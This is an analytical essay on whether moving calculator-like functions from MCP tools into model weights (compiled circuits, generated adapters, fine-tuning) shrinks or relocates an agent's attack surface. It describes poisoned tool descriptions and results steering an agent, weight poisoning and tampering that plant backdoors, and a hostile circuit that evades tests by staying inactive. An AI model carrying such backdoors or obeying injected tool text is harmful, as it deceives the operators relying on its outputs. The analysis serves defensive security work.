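# Moving computation from external tools into model weights: does the attack surface shrink or relocate?

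## Tools, weights and attack surfaces

An AI agent is a language model plus software that runs it in a loop, lets it call tools and returns the results to it. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a calculator, a database query or an email sender. The dominant standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. *How are AI Agents used?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counted 177,436 MCP tools that developers had published by February 2026.

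Some of these tools act on the world by, for example, sending an email or making a payment, which a model without them could only describe. Others only compute something, and their functions can now be put into the model's own weights instead, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. Sah (2026) did this for arithmetic in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, writing circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication directly into existing models from IBM and Alibaba. On 1,200 six-digit problems, the two models reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy without an outside program.

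An agent built on such a model doesn't need the calculator, so it no longer depends on the calculator's author, the machine it runs on or the connection to that machine. Does an attacker then have fewer ways to interfere, or about as many in different places?

### What happens when an agent calls a tool

Suppose an agent checking an invoice has to add 482,913 and 76,258. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification's page *Tools* (2026) includes a suitable tool as an example. The tool's name is "calculate_sum", its description is "Add two numbers", and its schema (the formal list of its inputs) requires two numbers, a and b.

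The Model Context Protocol (2025) overview names three pieces of software involved besides the model: the host, the client and the server. The host is the application the user runs, and the client is a connector inside it. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's own computer or on a stranger's. Computing the sum then takes five steps.

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server replies with a name, a description and an input schema for each.
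2. The host puts these definitions into the model's context, the text from which the model works. Anthropic's *Define tools* prints the template for Claude: the tool definitions go into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, next to whatever the developer wrote there.
3. The model emits a structured request containing the tool's name and the two numbers, then stops generating.
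4. The client passes the request to the server, and the server runs its code.
5. The answer, 559,171, comes back as text. The host appends it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again, which carries on from there, perhaps with another call.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own." It receives a tool's schema and result, but never its code. The model therefore can't distinguish an honest server from a dishonest one with identical definitions until a result arrives, and even then a wrong sum looks much like a right one.

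The model relies on a tool's description to choose and use the tool, so even a cautious developer can't simply remove it. Anthropic ranks detailed descriptions as by far the most important factor in tool performance and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. The description also lets its author put text into the model's context.

Tool definitions can also change after the user has looked at them. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's set of tools to vary over time. It requires clients to distrust a server's annotations (its descriptions of how a tool behaves) unless they trust the server, and it recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call. Since the July 2026 revision, each request also stands alone, so any instance of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Two sums in a row may therefore come from different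 machines.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) sorts the openings in this cycle into four attack surfaces. The tool interface covers descriptions, schemas and returned values; the transport is the connection between client and server; and the server surface covers the server's code and dependencies. The fourth, composition, arises only when several tools or servers share a workflow, and it may matter most for a calculator. A calculator needs no dangerous permissions, but its description and output enter the same context the agent uses to decide whether to send an email, so a poisoned description or result can steer that decision. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on tool annotations also concludes that the risk belongs to the session and not to any one server, because users mix tools from several servers. The tools used alongside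 a calculator have also become more powerful. AISI found that tools which act on external systems rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads over 16 months.

### The same sum inside the forward pass

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. For each new token, the software turns the text so far into lists of numbers and sends them through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by its weights and applies simple, fixed functions, and the last layer produces a score for every possible next token. Running the lists through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

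If the weights contain a working adder, the model outputs the digits of the sum, 559,171, as its next tokens. It needs no tool definition in its context, sends no request off the host and gets no outside text back. Sah contrasts this with tool wrappers, which have to pause the model's output while an external interpreter runs the computation.

Such an adder can be compiled or trained in. Compiled weights are weights that a compiler calculates from a program, without training on examples, as in Sah's circuits. A trained-in function is one that the model has learned from examples, so no readable program for it exists. In March 2026, the company Percepta reported in its *Field Notes* that it had gone beyond arithmetic and built a computer inside a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, that executes C programs for millions of steps. Sah classes that system as a dedicated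 machine rather than a general language model that can also calculate.

Whether the computation happens in an external tool or in the model's weights, the host still runs, the rest of the model is still present, and the numbers still come from the context. Anyone who can alter the invoice can therefore alter the total.

### Weights as files

Weights, like tools, have a supply chain, which is everyone and everything that a component passes through before it runs, from author to registry to installer. A checkpoint is a file or set of files that holds a model's weights at one moment. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model to change its behaviour; LoRA is the best-known kind. Sah's arithmetic circuit for the IBM model is a comparable add-on of 15.2 megabytes, small enough to email. Someone has to make, store and load that file.

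A skill falls between the two. It is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. It comes from outside, like a tool, and enters the context as text, but it needs no server.

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures, both standard in software security, apply to all of these files. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Altering one bit of the file changes the hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether a file has changed, and pinning uses this to fix a dependency to one exact version. A digital signature combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the key's owner signed exactly this file. Neither method is evidence that the contents are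 harmless, which, for a file of several million numbers, is harder to establish than whether the file has changed or whose key signed it.

An attacker can corrupt a model's weights during training or afterwards. Poisoning means placing harmful examples in the model's training or fine-tuning data. Weight tampering means changing the weights directly, in storage, in transit or in memory. Either can produce a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. An adder with a backdoor might pass every test but give wrong totals for one supplier's invoices.

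### What an attack surface is

Roughly, an attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can change what a system does or take something from it. Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Attack Surface Definitions* and found that professionals don't all mean the same thing by the phrase. The definitions that allow measurement are the useful ones for comparing tools with weights.

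Attack surface measurement began with Windows, when Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 features that attackers tend to exploit, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, extended the list to 20, gave each instance of a feature a weight and added up the weights. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3, or 395.4 after an administrator followed a security checklist. Machines with similar lockdowns escaped the Code Red worm. The paper describes an attack surface along three dimensions: targets and enablers (what the attacker wants to control and what helps the attacker control it), channels and protocols, and access rights.

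An expert still had to draw up the list. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, replaced it with a definition. For a system in a given environment, the attack surface is a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry and exit points, the methods through which data enters or leaves the system.
- C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, through which outsiders reach those methods.
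- I is the set of untrusted data items, meaning lasting data such as files that the system reads or writes and that an attacker could also reach.

A method counts as an entry point if it calls another system and receives a result, or if it reads a file. This definition puts both a tool's answer and a model's checkpoint on the attack surface.

System A has a larger surface than system B only if A's M, C and I each include everything in B's, and at least one includes something more. Manadhata and Wing prove that, other things being equal, every potential attack on B is then also a potential attack on A, and A is open to further ones. If neither surface contains the other, the definition gives no ranking.

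Not every opening matters equally, so they also assign each one a ratio of damage potential (the harm an attacker can do by using it) to effort (the work of gaining the access rights it requires). The measurement sums these ratios separately over M, C and I. It assumes that every opening hides an exploitable flaw, since nobody can predict which ones do, so it doesn't measure code quality. It does seem to track something real, because most of the vulnerability patches they examined in open-source programs such as Firefox lowered it.

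Both papers warn that adding up a system's openings can misrepresent its risk. Howard and colleagues point out that if one system has N openings of one class and none of another, and a second system has the reverse, the totals can be equal while the risks are quite different. Manadhata and Wing compare a system with 1,000 entry points of ratio 1 to one with a single entry point of ratio 999. Summing the ratios ranks the first as more exposed, although it intuitively seems safer. They did not expect such extremes among similar systems, but replacing a handful of small openings around a calculator with one opening into the weights of the whole model may be such a case.

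A count of entry points also omits the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to behave correctly for a system's security to hold. To get a correct sum from a tool, a user has to trust the model, the host, the connection, the server and the libraries that the server loads. Putting an adder in the weights shortens this list at run time but adds the compiler or the training data, and whoever controlled them. An operator can also limit what a calculator can affect by running it in an isolated process with no access to anything else. Sah's construction keeps the circuit's internal wires apart from the model's original ones, but a maliciously made file may not preserve that separation. Software that loads extra weights will load malicious ones too unless something checks them, and those can affect everything the model writes.

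### Shrinking or relocating

When a function moves from a tool into weights, the attack surface shrinks if fewer parties or channels can alter the function's behaviour, or if an attacker who compromises it gains access to less. The attack surface relocates if the vulnerabilities removed with the tool reappear where the weights are made, stored or loaded.

Suppose a company already runs an open model from its own checkpoint. It compiles an adder in-house, merges it into that checkpoint and shuts down the calculator's server. This removes the returned result from M and the connection from C, while the checkpoint was already in I. If the company already trusted the compiler and the people who run it, the new attack surface lies strictly inside the old one, so it has shrunk in the full formal sense.

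If the company downloads an adapter from someone it doesn't know, it still removes the connection but adds a new file and a new author. Neither attack surface then contains the other, so comparing them depends on the ratios, which conflict. A bad adapter can do more damage than a bad calculator in a sealed process. But whoever controls a calculator's server can change its answers at any time, while a malicious author has to get the adapter right before the download, after which a pinned hash blocks changes.

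Moving computation into the weights can also easily bring no security benefit. If the agent still uses the same MCP server for exchange rates, the server's operator can still write into the context. If the company keeps the calculator as a fallback, it keeps the old attack surface and adds any that the weights introduce.

When a function moves from a tool into the model's weights, the defences around the tool don't move with it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers, with the underlying model and tool execution in separate layers, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Because Chu defines the layers as having disjoint trust boundaries, this claim is closer to a consequence of the definition than to a measurement. It still seems right for a calculator moved into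 the weights, since a log of tool calls would not record sums the model does itself.

A defender's options for dealing with a component therefore matter as much as the number of openings. Those options depend on the answers to four questions, which apply to both tools and weights.

- Which is easier to audit? An auditor inspects a component to find out what it does, including what it does only rarely.
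- Which is easier to attest? Attestation is signed evidence of who made a component, from what and by which process.
- Which is easier to reproduce? A reproducible build is one that anyone can repeat from the source to get a bit-identical result, which exposes any tampering between source and product.
- Which is easier to patch? Once a component turns out to be bad, someone has to replace it everywhere it runs. The operator of a remote calculator can do that for every user at once, and could break it for every user by the same route.

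## Ways of putting a function into model weights

A developer can put a calculator's function into a model by compiling a program into weights, generating an adapter from a written description, or fine-tuning on worked examples.

### From program to weights

A transformer's working memory is a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which passes through the model's layers. Both models in Sah's experiments originally use 2,560 numbers per token. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens' lists into the current token's, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, computes new numbers from a single token's list. Both parts add their output to the list instead of replacing it, so results accumulate from layer to layer.

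A compiler uses the residual stream much as an ordinary compiler uses a processor's registers. It gives each variable its own positions (dimensions) in the stream and turns each step into weights. Fetching a digit from elsewhere in the text becomes an attention operation, and calculating with it becomes an MLP operation. A step that depends on an earlier result has to come later in the stack, so the longest chain of dependent steps determines how many layers the program needs. Towards Data Science's *I Built a Tiny Computer Inside a Transformer* works through a small program of this kind, in which a new variable can reuse the dimensions of one that is no longer needed.

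Take the units column of 482,913 + 76,258. The digits 3 and 8 make 11, so an adder has to write 1 and carry 1. An MLP has no "if" statement with which to ask whether the column reached ten, but it can apply relu, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, give a general formula for such tests on whole numbers. For a column sum z it becomes

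carry = relu(z − 9) − relu(z − 10).

When z is 11, the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1, and when z is 7, it gives 0 − 0 = 0. Its coefficients and offsets are all fixed, so a compiler can write them directly into the MLP's weights. A later step subtracts ten times the carry from z to get the digit and adds the carry to the next column.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav made this style of programming systematic in 2021 with RASP, a language whose operations match what transformers can do. RASP's purpose, according to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), is to let people reason about transformers through symbolic programs instead of network details. Google DeepMind's *Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into standard transformers. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that Tracr turns a program's rules about which tokens to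 read into attention matrices and stores functions with a finite set of inputs as lookup tables. The compiler must also keep variables orthogonal so that reading one doesn't pick up traces of another, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

Researchers built Tracr to produce models whose workings they already knew, so that they could check whether interpretability methods recovered the right explanation. They weren't trying to replace tools. A Tracr model runs a single program and has no language ability.

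### A computer in the weights

Compiling a general-purpose machine into the weights avoids having to compile every function separately. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer with suitable weights, run in a loop, can emulate a simple computer. Its input sequence holds both the instructions and the memory.

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes Percepta's system, a practical version of this idea. The system's weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set to which C programs can be compiled. The model receives a program as tokens and writes an execution trace, a line-by-line record of the computation. It works out the machine's current state by looking back at earlier lines. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

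The main difficulty was speed. Attention normally compares the current token with every earlier one, so each step takes longer as the trace grows. Percepta restricted each attention lookup to two dimensions. The value at memory index j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a lookup of index i uses the query (i, 1). Their dot product is 2ij − j², which equals i² − (i − j)² and is therefore largest when j = i. The keys are points on a plane, and the best match always lies on their outer boundary, where software can find it in time that grows with the logarithm of the trace's length. The model has seven layers and 36 numbers per token. It produces more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, and it ran a compiled solver on a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes an independent attempt to validate the claims and concludes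 that LLMs can be computers.

In *Loom*, Turkcan (2026) built a related machine that implements 22 instructions in eight layers and executes one instruction per forward pass. Its whole state, including the program, is stored in a fixed-size block of numbers. In both designs, the weights hold the machine, and someone supplies the program as data at run time. Percepta's prototype therefore moves the interpreter into the weights but leaves the function in the context, where anyone who can write to it might alter the function. Tzamos expects that developers could compile arbitrary programs directly into the weights, as Sah did for arithmetic.

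### Circuits inside an existing model

Adding a circuit to a working language model is harder than building a Tracr model from scratch, because the existing architecture rescales the circuit's numbers. Before each attention or MLP step, an operation called RMSNorm divides a token's list of numbers by the list's overall size. A column sum of 11 therefore becomes 11λ, where λ depends on everything else in the list and can vary more than 250-fold, so comparing the result with ten doesn't show whether the sum was ten or more.

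Sah's circuits carry a reference dimension whose value is always 1. It arrives as λ, so the ratio of the two numbers is 11 whatever λ happens to be. An MLP can't divide, but it can approximate the ratio by adding up many terms. For a value x,

x ≈ (12Δ/π²) · Σₖ SiLU(−e^(kΔ)·λ) · (−e^(kΔ)·λx), with Δ = 0.55.

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that these models already use, and k runs over a range of whole numbers. Changing λ only shifts the terms along an evenly spaced grid, which hardly affects their sum. The grid spacing causes a relative error of less than one part in 100,000.

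Sah made room for the variables by lengthening each token's list by 1,140 numbers in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and by 2,555 in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Rescaling the original dimensions slightly keeps the extra length from disturbing the model's normalization. In Granite, the first 11 of the 40 layers find the operator and the two numbers, the next 19 calculate the result, and the last ten turn it into tokens. Sah scheduled these layers by hand, and the headline accuracies are for the hand-made versions. An automatic compiler can now produce a six-digit Granite circuit in 2.7 seconds, but its circuits were somewhat less accurate, scoring 93.7% on Granite and 95.7% on Qwen in a test that included awkward prompts.

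The circuit acts only on a plain expression such as "482913 + 76258 =". It adds and subtracts numbers of up to six digits, and multiplies two numbers with at most seven digits between them. It does not act on expressions with currency signs, decimals or thousands separators, and it did not activate on any of 10,400 test texts outside its domain. If an agent copies "$482,913" from an invoice into a sum, the circuit stays inactive and the model uses its ordinary, unreliable arithmetic without showing an error message. Sah also warns that a hostile circuit could escape behavioural tests by staying inactive in the same way.

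A circuit can calculate correctly and still make the model less accurate. In an early Granite version, the circuit wrote its answers one digit per token, but Granite normally handles numbers in chunks of up to three digits. On 60 school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 68.33% to 36.67%. The circuit's results were exact in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, but Granite misread them, in one case copying 1245 as 1.2.4.5. Writing the answers in Granite's usual chunks raised accuracy to 70%. On all 14 comparisons of general ability, the final versions of both models stayed within limits that Sah had set in advance.

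### One model inside another

A function put into the weights can itself be a trained model. In LM², Chawla and Dhiman put a small story generator inside Qwen3.5-0.8B, which handles the conversation. An earlier system, QwenPU, ran a story model as a program on a processor compiled into the weights, and used about 25,000 host tokens for each character of the story. LM² instead compiles the story model's own calculations into layers and uses one token per character.

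This required a purpose-built story model whose hidden units output only 0 or 1 and whose sums stay small enough for the host's number format to represent exactly. The compiled version adds 40 layers in front of the host's original 24, and the merged checkpoint occupies 18.1 gigabytes, compared with roughly 1.6 for 0.8 billion parameters at two bytes each. The restrictions also made the story model worse at predicting text. LM²'s generator needs 1.145 bits per character of unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU ran.

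LM² combines compiled weights with a function learned through training. Chawla and Dhiman can check that the compiled layers produce the same characters as the original integer model, and in their test runs the outputs matched. But that integer model was trained on 50 million characters of stories. A host program outside the weights still decides whether a message asks for a story and runs the generation.

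Some researchers now have an AI write the weights instead of using a fixed compiler. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a separate model without gradient training. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) has an AI agent write new capabilities into language models, and *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) replicates earlier work of this kind with Claude. This approach needs no training examples, but two runs may produce different weights because a language model doesn't apply fixed rules as a compiler does.

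### Generating an adapter from a description

Some functions are easy to describe but hard to program, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) generates an adapter for such a function from a written specification. The developer describes the task once, a pair of larger models produces a small file, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model runs that file on the developer's machine.

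One of the larger models rewrites the description as a "pseudo-program", which is a cleaner statement of the task with a few examples. The other reads both texts and produces a LoRA. A LoRA changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where A and B are two much thinner matrices, so it needs far fewer numbers than a new W would. The system keeps 64 learned versions of each thin matrix for each type of module, and the generating model's output determines only the proportions in which to mix them. The resulting LoRA has about 38.5 million parameters. At run time, the small model loads the LoRA and reads the pseudo-program before each input.

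Zhang and colleagues trained the generating model on ten million examples that GPT-5.2 wrote, each with a specification, an input and the desired output. On new specifications from the same collection, the small model gave exactly the right output 73.78% of the time, compared with 9.84% when it had only a prompt. Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, scored 68.70% with a prompt. On 1,618 specifications that users submitted, the small model scored 50.68% and Qwen3-32B scored 51.85%.

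Such accuracy may be good enough for sorting log messages, but not for adding up invoices. It also means a correct specification doesn't guarantee a correct function. Each file is about 23 megabytes and works offline with a shared base model of about 430 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues compare these files to Python modules and expect developers to distribute them through package managers, which would give them much the same supply chain as a tool.

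### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning needs only problems and their answers. The training software runs the model on a problem, measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. It repeats this over thousands of examples. With a LoRA, training changes only the matrices A and B, not the original weights.

Training can produce any procedure that fits the examples, even one unlike the method taught in school, and the weights come with no description of it. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* describes one exception, in which Friedman and colleagues trained a restricted type of transformer that can be converted into a readable program after training. An ordinary LoRA is not restricted in this way.

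Sah fine-tuned adapters to compare with the circuits, using 6.9 million parameters for Granite and 6.0 million for Qwen. Training ran for 400 steps on 12,800 addition, subtraction and multiplication problems. The Granite adapter reached 42.2% and the Qwen adapter reached 61.7%.

### How accurate each version is

The adapters' two figures are not directly comparable with the circuits' 99.17% and 100%, because they come from a separate arithmetic test. The circuits' figures come from 1,200 problems with numbers of one to six digits. They use a measure that Sah calls ALU-prefix accuracy, after the part of a processor that does arithmetic, which counts only the tokens the circuit itself writes. An untouched model has no circuit, so Sah scored it on the first whole number in its output, the "leading integer".

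| Version | Measure | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | Leading integer | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Compiled circuit | Leading integer | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Compiled circuit | ALU prefix | 99.17% | 100% |
| Python tool | Leading integer and ALU prefix | 100% | not reported |
| Untouched model | Separate arithmetic test | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Separate arithmetic test | 42.2% | 61.7% |
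| Compiled circuit | Separate arithmetic test | 96.7% | 99.7% |

The circuits did much better than the adapters on the test given to both. But the Qwen adapter did worse than Qwen without it, which suggests that the adapter was poorly trained and that its score is weak evidence of what fine-tuning can achieve. Sah cites Liu and Low, who in 2023 fine-tuned a LLaMA model that outperformed GPT-4 on arithmetic.

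For an invoice, the leading integer matters more than the ALU prefix, because the agent uses the whole number it reads. In a detailed trace of Qwen's errors, the circuit had computed every answer correctly, but the language model then added extra digits. For 10 + (−8), the circuit produced 2 and the model added a 0, giving 20. These errors disappeared when the sum was inside a sentence. Some of Granite's errors came from rounding in the circuit itself, which used a low-precision number format.

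The Python tool's 100% also depends on Sah's use of a router, a host program that recognizes the expression and passes it to Python. The model didn't have to decide to call a tool or copy the numbers into a request. An agent that does those things itself can make mistakes before Python receives anything.

### Why move a calculation inside

Sah's main reason for putting a function into weights is that some systems don't allow a model to run code on the host. An operator can load a checkpoint more easily than a separate interpreter on an air-gapped machine, which has no network connection, or in software that executes only neural networks. A circuit also lets generation continue without a pause, which helps a server that produces text for many users at once. Zhang and colleagues care more about independence from remote models, which providers may update without notice. Tzamos argues that the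 trace of a computation inside the model shows every intermediate step, whereas a tool returns only an answer.

Critics reply that ordinary tools already do this work well. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (u1hcw9nx, 2026) called computation "easy to hand off to a tool, and arguably more predictable that way". Tools are also faster. Percepta's machine generates 30,000 tokens a second and uses up to five per instruction, so it may execute as few as 6,000 instructions a second, while an ordinary processor executes billions. Sah concedes that where a system can freely call Python, doing so is "straightforward and incurs zero weight overhead". Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a specialist model can run locally without being embedded in another.

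For most agents, then, speed and accuracy are poor reasons to replace a calculator. Security could be a better reason, but removing a calculator shrinks the attack surface less than removing a general code interpreter would. Sah argues that running arbitrary Python or shell code expands the attack surface, and a calculator doesn't need to run arbitrary code.

### One function in three forms

Suppose a company's invoice-checking agent needs a function that adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers within the limits of Sah's circuits. The company doesn't want to write the function and can get it from a stranger in any of three forms.

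- **Form A, a Python tool.** The company installs a package from a public registry. It contains a few lines of arithmetic, the code of an MCP server that offers them to the agent, and a list of other packages on which it depends.
- **Form B, a compiled circuit in a checkpoint.** The company downloads a copy of Granite into which someone has already merged an arithmetic circuit like Sah's. About 1.3 million nonzero weights make up the circuit, and they arrive in the same files as the billions that handle language. A source program and a compiler exist somewhere, but the company receives only their output.
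- **Form C, a fine-tuned adapter.** The company keeps its own copy of Granite and adds a downloaded LoRA that someone trained on worked sums. The adapter has several million parameters and no source program. An adapter as inaccurate as Sah's would be useless for invoices, so the company would need one with better training, but it would still receive the same kind of file.

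## Which tools can be replaced by weights

A forward pass can't access anything outside the model, such as a file, a clock or a bank. Weights can therefore replace a tool only if its output depends only on its input and the call has no other effect. Adding two numbers meets both conditions. Fetching today's exchange rate fails the first because the rate isn't in the input, and paying a supplier fails the second because the payment happens outside the model.

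### Taking an inventory

To apply this rule, an operator can ask two things about each tool. Would the same input have to give the same answer tomorrow, on another machine, with the network unplugged? And would anything besides the answer be different after the call? An invoice-checking agent might have these tools:

| Tool | What it needs besides its input | Can it move? |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the line items | Nothing | Yes |
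| Verify an account number's check digits | Nothing | Yes |
| Confirm that the account belongs to the supplier | The supplier database | No |
| Count the days until payment is due | Today's date | Yes, if the host puts the date in the context |
| Convert euros to dollars | Today's exchange rate | Only the multiplication |
| Remember which invoices have come in | Storage that lasts between calls | No |
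| Pay the invoice | Access to the bank | No |

Moving only the currency converter's arithmetic into the weights gains little, since the agent still has to call a server for the rate. Data that rarely changes is a borderline case. A table of sales tax rates could go into the weights, but it would be wrong from the next change in the law until someone replaced the weights file.

Some functions that pass the test are still hard to build. Sah left division out of the arithmetic circuits because of limits on their size and number format, although a circuit of fixed depth can in theory divide. A loop with no fixed limit on its length doesn't fit into a single forward pass, so the model has to write out the steps, as Percepta's machine does. Functions other than arithmetic can also move into weights. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, an AI agent wrote modules that evaluate logical expressions, check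 whether a walk ends where it started, and multiply numbers of up to 20 digits.

The labels that servers attach to their tools don't identify which tools weights could replace, because no label indicates that a tool's output depends only on its input. According to the Model Context Protocol project, a server can declare that a tool only reads (readOnlyHint) and that it deals with a closed domain (openWorldHint set to false). Both labels fit a calculator, but they also fit a tool that looks up suppliers in a local database, whose output also depends on what the database contains.

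Many tools have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry and found no labels on 26.0% of them. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of its own. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share was 47.2%. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started a random sample of locally installed servers and found no labels on 58.8% of their tools. Under the protocol, clients should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, perhaps destructively, and reaches outside its own environment. That default is sensible for deciding when to ask a user's permission, but an inventory of replaceable tools that relied on it would leave out most calculators.

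An operator who wants to know whether a tool reads or sends anything has to look at its code, because the tool's description may not match it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) treats such mismatches as a security problem, since agents choose tools by their descriptions.

### How many tools qualify

The best evidence on how many tools could move into weights is AISI's census, which Merlin Stein published in March 2026. Stein gathered 73,338 candidate MCP servers from GitHub, the Smithery registry and two lists of MCP servers. He removed duplicates and unpopular entries, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard those that weren't servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

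The same model then sorted the tools into three categories, using each tool's name, description and input schema, plus a summary of its server's documentation. Perception tools gather information, reasoning tools process it, and action tools change something outside the model. The categories come from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which NIST, the US standards agency, published after a workshop with about 140 experts.

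| Category | Examples | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Database queries, web search | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Calculators, simulations, planning, memory | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Payments, browser control, running code | 36.0% | 64.8% |

The rule excludes perception tools, which read external state, and action tools, which change it. That leaves about 23,800 reasoning tools as the obvious candidates for replacement.

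Some reasoning tools can't be replaced by weights either. Memory tools count as reasoning tools, but they have to keep what they store between calls. One of AISI's examples of a reasoning tool audits the accessibility of any website, which requires fetching the page.

The larger complication is that code interpreters count as action tools, even when they run in a sandbox (an isolated environment). This classification is reasonable because an interpreter can delete files or contact a server. But an agent may use one only to total a column or sort a list, which is pure computation and could in principle move into the weights. The true figure could therefore be higher than 3.3%, but the census doesn't record what programs the interpreters ran, so we can't tell by how much.

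To validate the model's classifications, fourteen people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning each classified 100 items. They agreed with the model a respectable 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.7. The 19% disagreement rate is larger than the reasoning category's 13.4% share, so that share could be noticeably off, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

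The download figures are weaker evidence. They cover only the 3,854 servers that Stein could match to packages on npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python. They count installations, not calls, and treat each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A calculator installed once counts as one use, whether an agent calls it a thousand times or not at all. Developers are also overrepresented. Software and IT servers made up 90% of these downloads, compared with 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded.

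The census also leaves out private tools, and its download data leave out remote-only servers. The second gap has become more serious. Afsar found that between July 14 and August 22, 2026, remote-only servers rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the official registry and overtook those that users install locally. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) found about 1.18 million tools on the remote servers that responded without a login, more than six times the number in AISI's census. Pouryousef and colleagues judged 39.3% of these safe to call as read-only tools, but that is not an estimate of how many could be replaced by weights, because read-only tools include some that could not be, such as product search.

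Even on a generous estimate of how many code interpreters weights could replace, most of what agents install has to stay outside the model. Moving one tool into the weights may not remove the need for its server, either. AISI's servers average about nine tools each, and most servers mix categories. If a calculator shares a server with a tool that fetches prices, the company still has to keep the server.

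### A ledger of ways in

The company's calculator runs on a separate server, and its agent already runs on IBM's Granite, which the company downloaded from a model hub, a website that distributes checkpoints. The list below compares the three forms of the calculator by who and what can alter the results the agent gets.

| Party or channel | A: Python tool | B: circuit in a checkpoint | C: adapter |
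|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the package and its dependencies | Present | Vanish | Vanish |
| Package registry | Present | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Update channel | Present | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Tool description | Present | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Returned text | Present | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Server's host and connection, if remote | Present | Vanish | Vanish |
| Circuit's author and compiler | Absent | New | Absent |
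| Adapter's author and training data | Absent | Absent | New |
| Base checkpoint | There anyway, from IBM | There anyway, but now from a stranger | There anyway, from IBM |
| Model hub | There anyway | There anyway, with a new uploader | There anyway, with a new uploader |
| Loader | There anyway | There anyway, sometimes with new code | There anyway, but must also apply the adapter |
| Inference software | There anyway | There anyway, but now computes the sum | There anyway, but now computes the sum |

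The entries that vanish do so only for this function, not for the agent's other tools.

Several of the entry points that disappear are open by default. AISI's example of a typical installation uses the latest version of a package from npm, so the company would run whatever the publisher uploaded last. Tool descriptions change less often. Afsar cites a study by Bharti, who followed 19,099 servers for 88.6 days and found that descriptions changed on only 8.6% of them.

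Operators can use the text their tools return for their own purposes without breaking into anything. Pouryousef and colleagues found 226 servers that put advertisements into their tools' results, and on about half of these the operators had inserted the ads themselves. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored. Such servers are rare, making up 0.57% of the open servers even when those that only declare advertising are included. A calculator is unlikely to carry ads, but its operator can return a wrong total through the same channel.

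#### What the compiler adds

For form B, whoever controls the compiler controls the circuit, and the compiler takes inputs besides the program. Sah's compiler needs the base checkpoint, the tokenizer's data (how the model cuts text into tokens) and a few dozen calibration values, which record the typical size of the model's internal numbers. A wrong value in any of these can produce a faulty circuit from a correct program. The calibration values can be estimated from the weights alone, without outside text. When Sah did this, the Granite circuit still scored 96.3%, compared with 96.7% for the standard version.

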